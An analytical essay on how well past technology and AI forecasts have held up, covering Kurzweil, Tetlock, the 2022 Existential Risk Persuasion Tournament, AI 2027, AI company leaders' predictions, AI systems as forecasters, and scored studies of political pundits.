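Diamandis and Luu worked from the same Wikipedia list. The volunteers, mostly recruited through LessWrong, rated predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply on the forum, is the source of the three ways of combining their ratings. It objects that Luu's strict reading treats very different errors alike. For example, someone who predicted in 1960 that an unlikely event would happen in 2010 was technically wrong if it happened in 2011, but understood the future far better than someone who expected it in 1965.

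A forecaster's hit rate also means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. According to Luu, the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his resolved bets, mostly by betting against other people's extravagant claims. A planner could learn little about a transformed world from this method, since it rarely predicts a big change until the change is nearly certain.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree more about how to use the record of past forecasts than about the record itself. Karnofsky argues that if bold forecasts come true a third or half of the time, forecasts of transformative AI deserve serious attention. He is right, since few planners would ignore a one-in-three chance of something so important. But Luu's strict scoring is the better guide for anyone who has to commit money to a particular date.

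Karnofsky also expects today's AI forecasts to do better because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them, while the novelists mostly guessed. Luu answers that a long report can still depend on a guess, such as how far the price of computing will fall. The successful forecasters in his own small sample knew their subjects in depth, which gives him some support. But he picked them from memory because he thought they had done well, so they are weak evidence that expertise made them successful.

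### Which way the errors run

Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecast events were as likely to come early as late, which gives planners no reason to move every date earlier. However, Mullins could measure an error in years only for events that had happened, about 56% of the forecasts in the statistical analysis. Forecasts of technologies that never arrived were clearly too optimistic, but they have no arrival date to compare. Forecasters as a group may therefore have expected too much even if the measured errors balance.

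Most of the events that experts predicted in the 1964 RAND study never happened. The rest happened about six years earlier, on average, than the experts expected.

Forecasts of energy costs have mostly been too pessimistic. Meng and colleagues (2021) compared the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies with what experts and simple statistical models would have predicted. The models assumed costs fall by a steady percentage each year, or each time total production doubles. They did better than the experts, but both underestimated progress in almost every technology.

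Experts were also too pessimistic about COVID-19 vaccines. In June 2020 Kane and colleagues asked 28 vaccine specialists when the American public would be able to get one. Their best guesses averaged September or October 2021, and their earliest plausible dates averaged June 2021. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, and every American adult was eligible by late April 2021. The question was about the general public, so April is the fair comparison, and the average best guess was about five months too late.

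The US Congressional Budget Office (2008) found that 75 American nuclear reactors on which construction began between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times as much to build as their owners had first estimated.

Forecasts of more extreme outcomes, both good and bad, have also failed. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu puts the actual rate in the United States at about 0.2 years a year. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, but that did not happen. After a quick look at other pessimists, Luu thinks they have been no more accurate than optimists.

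There is no good evidence of a general bias that planners could correct for. Whether forecasts are too optimistic or too pessimistic seems to depend on the kind of technology. Factories make solar panels by the million, and manufacturers learn from each generation how to make the next one more cheaply. Reactors are huge projects that builders often redesign for each site and that regulators can delay. AI software is more like solar panels, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials. A forecaster could therefore underestimate how quickly AI's abilities will improve while being too optimistic about the cures it will lead to.

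Even a correct forecast of a technology can lead to a wrong forecast of its use. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become much cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them, but people bought mobile phones instead.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from around 1950. More than a third of them put it 15 to 25 years away. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is soon enough to interest an audience but distant enough that few people will remember to check the prediction.

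Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, and many people have repeated this as proof that AI researchers know nothing special about timing. Grace later traced the result to an error in reading a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years ahead does not depend on that error. It suggests that many of the dates rested on little evidence, but the later ones may still turn out to be right, since someone who said "20 years" in 2010 was predicting 2030. Armstrong and Sotala's collection also consists largely of predictions from people who chose to publish a date, and those who expect AI soon have more reason to do so.

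### Experts and the public

The best-known evidence against expert forecasters comes from politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock spent 20 years collecting about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple formulas that extended past trends, according to The Washington Times (2012). When they were 80% or 90% sure of something, they were often right only 60% or 70% of the time. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out" (quoted in Luu).

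Technology may be more predictable than Tetlock's results suggest. Luu points out that Tetlock's questions included sudden events such as revolutions, which a chain of coincidences can start, while many technology forecasts are only about whether a trend will continue.

Some slow political changes are also more predictable. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined probabilities that experts gave in 1988 and 1997 for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no advantage. However, borders and nuclear arsenals rarely change, so forecasters can do well on them by expecting things to stay the same, an approach that would work badly if AI transformed society.

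Few studies compare experts' forecasts with the public's, and the best of them covers months rather than decades. In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to make four predictions about the size of the COVID-19 pandemic by the end of the year. For each prediction, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The experts were more accurate than even the most numerate members of the public, but they still badly underestimated the pandemic. On average, fewer than two of each expert's four ranges contained the right answer, compared with the three expected if the experts had been well calibrated.

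A 1998 Gallup poll asked Americans about life in 2025. Most correctly expected that the country would have elected a Black president and that gay marriage would be legal. Most also wrongly expected that cancer would be cured and that people would routinely live to 100. A few questions from one poll can't establish a bias, but these two medical predictions are close to what Amodei now expects from AI.

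### Why rare events are so hard to score

Forecasters can show skill on common events within a few years, but showing it on rare ones takes far longer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. That result had a 37% chance if 1% was right and a 90% chance if the true figure was 0.1%, so nobody can tell from it whether she exaggerated the danger tenfold. Even if 1% was right, she would need about 300 such forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

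Related events make this worse. If all 100 disasters depend on whether AI escapes human control, they amount to little more than one forecast.

A different scoring rule helps only a little in distinguishing forecasters who give an event different small probabilities. If the event happens, the Brier score is 0.98 for someone who gave it a 1% chance and 0.998 for someone who gave it 0.1%. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability each person gave to what happened, separates them much better, with penalties of 4.6 and 6.9. But if the event doesn't happen, their logarithmic scores are also almost the same.

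Nobody has a track record of predicting very good outcomes such as the end of ageing. Forecasters can build a record on intermediate milestones, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments for this. Planners could learn from these tournaments who is good at predicting when an AI system will do a month's research without help. They would learn much less about who can judge whether that system will cure diseases or cause a catastrophe.

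## How well forecasts of AI have done since 2022

Researchers, professional forecasters and company heads have made many predictions about AI with specific dates since 2022, and enough of those dates have passed to score the predictions. AI systems improved faster than most forecasters expected. Their forecasts about jobs and economic growth have been more accurate.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the most careful of these exercises. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts on 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores. The table shows the probability each group gave to the eventual outcome of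 four questions about AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad was the biggest surprise. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and scored 35 out of 42 points. Former medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which was officially certified, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

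Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

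Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did no better than extending the trend.

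### Accuracy and views on extinction

The organisers also wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about existential risk. The experts' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The most accurate participants did not mostly agree with either group, so their accuracy gave planners no reason to prefer one group's number.

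The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and found no consistent difference between the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

In the tournament, being right about 2025 did not go with any particular view of 2100. For anyone weighing very good and very bad outcomes, this matters more than the tournament's other results, because it means the tournament supports neither side in the argument over whether the danger is exaggerated. People who think it is often cite the superforecasters' low estimates and proven record, while people who think the danger is real can answer that superforecasters badly underestimated AI.

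The test is weak, though, because it had only 38 questions, few of them about AI, and could easily have missed a modest link between skill and beliefs. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI questions in the table, but general improvements in language models contributed to all four results, so they were not independent. Treated as a single result, they are about 2.5 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. Treating them as independent would raise that factor to about 65.

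That is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about the pace of AI, but a much weaker reason to adopt their 3% estimate of the chance of extinction, because extinction also depends on whether people would lose control of advanced systems and what those systems would then do.

The next large batch of XPT questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

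### Test scores, revenue and public concern

An earlier tournament had suggested that forecasters underestimate AI's test results in particular. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their combined forecasts only narrowly beat chance.

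Prieto doubted that some of the measures had much to do with AI. One was the computing power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so they cover a quieter period than the one that followed.

The newsletter AI Digest surveyed 421 people for their forecasts about 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to score the forecasts. The participants were far from typical. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would have extremely bad effects.

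| Question | At the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
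| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did quite well on the benchmarks. They were almost exactly right about two, too low on two and too high on one. People who believed advanced AI was near expected higher scores than the others, but were no more accurate. As in the XPT, near-term results could not show whose view of the long run was right.

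The forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. OpenAI rates how much its models could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the forecasters gave a 30% chance that it would raise this rating from medium to high, which it did. They also expected about three times as much public concern about AI as there was.

Survey respondents forecast only about half the true revenue, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple in a year when it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

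### What experts and the public expected in 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares many groups' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Much of his evidence comes from the LEAP surveys, in which he takes part.

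| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts' median: 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming | Todd's own forecast: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

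The experts' FrontierMath forecast comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). AI passed the score they had expected for 2030 about four years early. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd forecast a score well above the average of the experts, the superforecasters and the public, but AI reached more than double that score a year before the date of his forecast.

The evidence is weaker for another of Todd's examples, the "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR measures. This is how long a software task can be, in hours of a skilled person's time, for an AI system to complete it with a given success rate. Todd writes that most forecasters expected a horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 and that AI reached it in April.

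LEAP asked its panel the question between 20 April and 11 May, and told them that the best result so far was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median answers of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was above the public's forecast and slightly below the other two. Anthropic had announced a preview of Mythos on 7 April, so the system that more than doubled the record already existed when the survey opened. The panelists may have underestimated AI, but they were also working from an out-of-date measurement.

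The same survey casts doubt on Todd's ranking of the groups. In 2022, superforecasters clearly expected slower progress than experts did. By 2026, their median date for AI to reach a time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, which still expected the slowest progress. Superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes and may now expect faster progress than experts do.

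AI researchers have changed their forecasts too. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise next. Three moves in the same direction suggest that researchers reacted too little to new evidence each time, although different people answered each survey.

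### The proofs of 2026

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd reports that in December 2024 researchers' median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. In September 2026, about 28 years ahead of the forecast, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

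Only months earlier, AI's results in research mathematics had been modest. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of Paul Erdős's conjectures, but mathematicians generally regarded them as easy. One turned out to be a problem from a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

Researchers whose median date was 2054 may still have thought a proof in 2026 was possible. If the median marks an even chance, as in the survey's question about machines doing every task, many of them must have allowed for much earlier dates. A planner who read only the median would have missed this. In 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Todd gave the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

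A few people expected more. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the advances in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". But some bold forecasts were wrong too. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, includes Aidan McLau's estimate of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. He was probably closer to the truth than the median researcher, but a funder who relied on his date would have been wrong.

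AI also did better on test problems than on unsolved ones. By autumn 2026, the best models scored about 90% on the hardest FrontierMath problems with known answers. FrontierMath also has 49 open problems, which mathematicians have graded by importance. By then AI had solved five of these alone, and people working with AI had solved another five, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The ten include one of the three problems graded as breakthroughs and one of the six graded as major advances.

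### "AI 2027"

The most detailed public forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates an imaginary company's programming and then its research, which leads to superintelligence. Because the scenario gives dates and numbers, the AI Futures Project can estimate how fast real progress is compared with the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, 12 months of its events would take 16 months.

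The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted that SWE-Bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

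Some of that increase may come from the grading method. The August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-Bench Verified, where progress had been among the slowest. The result for 2025 also depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Averaging within categories first gives about 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. The group is grading its own work, but it publishes its calculations and has reported mistakes that count against it.

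*AI 2027* was much less accurate about politics and security. It predicted that the Chinese government would have combined the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. It also predicted that the leading American company would be secure against the best criminal hackers, but the AI Futures Project thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is. Its worst numerical prediction was about public attention to AI, though the group now wonders if it chose a poor measure.

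Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd.

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the comparison relies too much on benchmarks, which makes *AI 2027* look more accurate than it was. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and that AI can handle only much shorter tasks there. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

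This objection is serious because a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark, and much of a researcher's job can't be marked that way. The choice of success rate also matters a lot. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's best-known chart requires only 50% success. Mythos managed tasks of about 16 hours at that rate and about three hours at 80%. A company that needs reliable work should plan around the three-hour figure or a lower one.

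Members of the AI Futures Project moved their forecast dates later during 2025. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one member's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using.

### The heads of AI companies

Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. Some of their best-known forecasts did worse than that, or at least clearly missed their dates.

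In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) says the forecast had "failed utterly" by September 2025. The collection of 2025 predictions says Amodei was probably wrong but the true share may have been quite high. The forecast is hard to judge partly because he did not say whose code he meant, and programmers at an AI company adopt these tools long before those at a bank.

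Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, said in 2025 that within a year large businesses would have AI "employees" with their own memories, roles and company accounts. Futurism calls that forecast dead wrong. Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. AI had not reached that level by then, at least if the comparison covers everything a person can do.

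Anthropic's most important forecast is nearly due. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the forecast testable and explains why its author is sceptical. The proofs AI produced in 2026 meet Anthropic's standard in mathematics, but the forecast covers most disciplines.

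The leaders' record looks better or worse depending on which forecasts a scorer picks. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, counts four misses out of five settled forecasts. But it collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which tend to be extreme. Todd's more favourable judgement is based on the general direction of what the leaders said. They have been a better guide to the pace of AI than the median researcher, provided that listeners add some months or a year to the leaders' predicted dates.

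### Jobs and growth

The leaders have a worse record on AI's effects. In 2026, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" (Thubron, *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*). He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by now.

Amodei said in 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level office jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. That forecast runs to 2030, though Amodei now talks more about productivity. He says that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and get ten times as much done. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* notes that Altman and Amodei softened their warnings shortly before their companies planned to sell shares to the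 public. It adds that the Yale Budget Lab has found no major change so far in the jobs most exposed to AI.

Most other forecasters were about right. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most of the forecasters he compares also expected no large effect on growth or employment by late 2026. But anyone who assumed no change would have been about right too, so this success is weak evidence of how well the same people can forecast the 2030s.

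The record fits a distinction that the commentator Richard Hanania draws in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He writes that people who predicted AI would improve quickly have clearly been right, but that the transformation of the world others predicted has not yet happened. AI revenue is far higher than almost everyone expected, so many customers must find AI useful, but it is still small compared with the world economy.

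A planner should not correct every AI forecast in the same direction, because forecasts of test scores and revenue have usually been too low, while those of job losses and public alarm have more often been too high. Nobody has scored forecasts of the outcomes that matter most here, such as cures for major diseases or a loss of control over AI.

### Why forecasters were too slow

One reason Todd gives for his errors is that AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends, but progress continued at the faster rate.

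Suppose the length of task that AI can do has been doubling every seven months and then starts doubling every four. Starting from one hour, it would reach 3.3 hours after a year on the old trend and 8 hours on the new one. A forecaster who averages the two growth rates would predict 5.1 hours. If the faster trend continues, her forecast will be about two-thirds of the actual length after one year and less than half of it after two, when she would predict 26 hours and the actual length would be 64.

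Averaging in this way is normally sensible. Unusually fast growth often slows down, and superforecasters built their records by starting from how often things have happened before and adjusting only slightly. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that follows forecasting closely, offers two explanations for why this method failed on AI. The forecasters may have been unlucky, since AI's abilities tend to improve together and dozens of missed forecasts may amount to one large miss, which even a good forecaster will sometimes make. Or AI may be a field where reasoning from a general theory, such as that more computing power brings regular gains, works better than relying on past frequencies.

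Bad luck could explain why XPT forecasters underestimated AI, since they all made their forecasts in the same few months of 2022. It is a less convincing explanation for people who had seen those results and then underestimated AI again in 2025 and 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an experienced AI forecaster reports that a mid-January prediction about METR's time horizon already looked too cautious by early March. However, the AI Digest survey shows that the error is avoidable, because its participants expected rapid change and predicted several benchmark results almost exactly.

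The second reason is that Todd had mistakenly treated a rise in a test score from 10% to 12% as the natural next step after a rise from 2% to 4%. If AI improves at a steady rate, a score that has doubled from 2% to 4% is more likely to double again, so the comparable step is from 10% to 20%.

Benchmark scores cannot keep doubling, because they stop at 100%. A better model is that the odds of solving a problem double in each period. A system that starts at 2% then reaches 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and 91%. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the rise from 2% to 8% in the first two periods would expect 20% after six periods, but the model gives 57%. Near the top, a straight line predicts too much. Extending the rise from 40% to 57% gives 91% two periods later, but the model gives 84%. AI Digest participants may have made a similar mistake when they predicted 88% on SWE-Bench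 Verified, where scores had already reached 72%.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI itself has become good at forecasting, which gives planners a cheaper source of probabilities. Karger, Bastani and colleagues created the main test, ForecastBench, which regularly gives AI systems new questions about future events. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

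In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the answers of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the benchmark's market questions.

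This too came sooner than most people expected. In LEAP's survey from February, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat ForecastBench's human standard by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. Within five months of the survey, AI had nearly closed the gap, though it has not yet clearly beaten the standard.

The comparison has weaknesses. The institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so it must estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), written before the July result, says that many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps more than judgement. It also quotes a superforecaster who warned that if enough systems enter, one will eventually win by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because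 it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself accepts that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

On questions from betting markets, AI systems can see the market price before they answer. *The copier line* finds that 437 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than that price, so they would have done better by copying it. An AI can match superforecasters and still give a planner no information beyond the market price.

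People and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest that ended in September 2026. The questions included the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. AI systems came first, second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times. One man in Texas built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. However, a panel of superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI answers in ten minutes for a few dollars.

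Planners mostly need answers to harder questions, including conditional ones such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments slow AI development for two years. About a year before the Metaculus Cup result, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters.

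Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a policy causes. For example, governments might be most likely to slow AI down after a serious accident. Catastrophe could then be more common in futures with a slowdown, even if the slowdown itself made it less likely. A forecaster can try to isolate the policy's effect by also asking about accidents, elections and anything else that affects both the policy and the outcome. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. Nobody can rerun history to check the answers, so the institute is testing the idea on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

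AI systems, like people, also seem to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, but AI seems to have solved one in September. Asking a system to adopt the views of someone who expects fast progress does not help much, because the system raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

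Long-range forecasts are the least tested, because competent AI forecasters have existed for only a year or two. Yann Riviere, who works for the forecasting company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years. Researchers could learn more by training a model only on old documents and testing its predictions about the decades that followed. For example, they could test whether a model trained only on documents from 1990 or earlier predicts the internet's effects. This would not test forecasts of the most extreme outcomes, because no technology in those decades cured most diseases or threatened everyone's life.

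## Whether media conventional wisdom is a reliable guide

A planner who doesn't follow forecasting tournaments will probably get her expectations of AI from the news. Conventional wisdom is the view assumed in most of the prominent coverage and commentary at a given time. It has a poor record as a forecast, but believing the opposite would not have worked much better.

### Famous mistakes

On 9 October 1903, a New York Times editorial suggested that people might need one million to ten million years to develop a working flying machine. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. Two days before the editorial, Samuel Langley's aircraft had failed publicly, dropping into the Potomac River. Lord Kelvin and the US Navy's chief engineer were also pessimistic about flight, so the editorial largely reflected expert opinion.

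In February 1995 Newsweek published an essay by Clifford Stoll, a scientist who had been online for two decades. He mocked the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. Amazon began selling books online within months, as The 1995 Blog's *‘The Internet? Bah!’* (2015) recounts. In a book published that year, Stoll also wrote that video on demand would "remain a dream". Some of his other complaints have aged better, such as his warning that computers isolate people from one another.

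These examples prove little because people remember them for being so wrong. If newspapers print 1,000 technology predictions in a decade and 90% come true, the other 100 could still fill a book of blunders. Overly optimistic mistakes are also easy to find. In July 1958 The New York Times, which had published the gloomy 1903 editorial, reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early learning machine, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. To measure a bias, researchers have to choose predictions without regard to how they turned out.

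### Scoring the pundits

Donaldson, Doubleday and three fellow students at Hamilton College in New York collected predictions by American political commentators for *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (2011). They listed the most widely read newspaper columnists and the most frequent guests on three Sunday television shows, drew 25 people at random, and later added the columnist George Will. They searched columns and transcripts from September 2007 to December 2008 and found 472 predictions they could check.

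A correct prediction earned one point, a wrong one lost a point, and a hedged one earned nothing. The students divided each person's total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten, so scores could run from −10 to 10. The economist Paul Krugman came first with a score of 8.2. Of his 17 predictions, 15 were right, one was wrong and one was hedged.

Hamilton College's executive summary reports that six of the 26 people did better than a coin flip, four did worse, and the other 16 were statistically no different from one. The college's press release, *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study*, gives nine better and two worse. Nine people scored above 5, which the students labelled "good", but three of them did not pass the statistical test, including the columnist Kathleen Parker, who had made only six predictions. The correct number who beat a coin flip is therefore probably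 six.

A coin flip is also an odd standard, because some of the predictions were close to certain. Maureen Dowd, for example, predicted that the United States would have a huge number of troops in Iraq for a long time. Democratic politicians scored well partly because they predicted that their own side would win in a year when it did. Reason's *Study Finds Liberal Pundits More Accurate Than Conservatives* quotes the journalist Megan McArdle, who compares the winners to mutual funds. The best funds of one year are no more likely than others to lead the next, because their strategy may just have suited that year's market.

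The scoring is also flawed because it gives no credit for justified uncertainty. A pundit who called a close election a toss-up would get zero, while one who guessed the winner would get a point. The study is good evidence that a regular place on television or in a newspaper does not guarantee accuracy, but planners can't use it to decide which commentators to trust.

### Fame and confidence

Tetlock's 20-year study scored political experts on the probabilities they gave, so a forecaster could get credit for being unsure. Colvin (2006), in *Ditch the 'Experts'*, reports that the experts did about equally badly whether or not they had doctorates, long experience or access to classified information. The only consistent difference he reports is that the most famous experts forecast worst.

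Donaldson and colleagues take a milder claim from Tetlock's book, that popularity raised experts' confidence but not their accuracy. In *Everybody’s an Expert*, Menand quotes Tetlock as finding that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues" who got less public attention.

Overconfidence alone can spoil a forecast. Suppose two experts each pick the right outcome 60% of the time, but one always says she is 60% sure and the other always says he is 90% sure. Her average Brier score is 0.24 and his is 0.33 (lower is better), although he knows as much as she does. A listener who knew his record could correct for this by treating his 90% as 60%.

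Tetlock attributed the differences between experts mainly to how they think. Hedgehogs, in the terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, explain everything with one big theory, while foxes combine many sources and often change their minds. Foxes forecast better, but hedgehogs are more entertaining television guests. In *How Accurate Are Your Pet Pundits?*, a 2006 column, Tetlock asks readers to imagine a media executive choosing between a guest who expects more of the same and one who expects radical Islamists to seize power and oil prices to soar.

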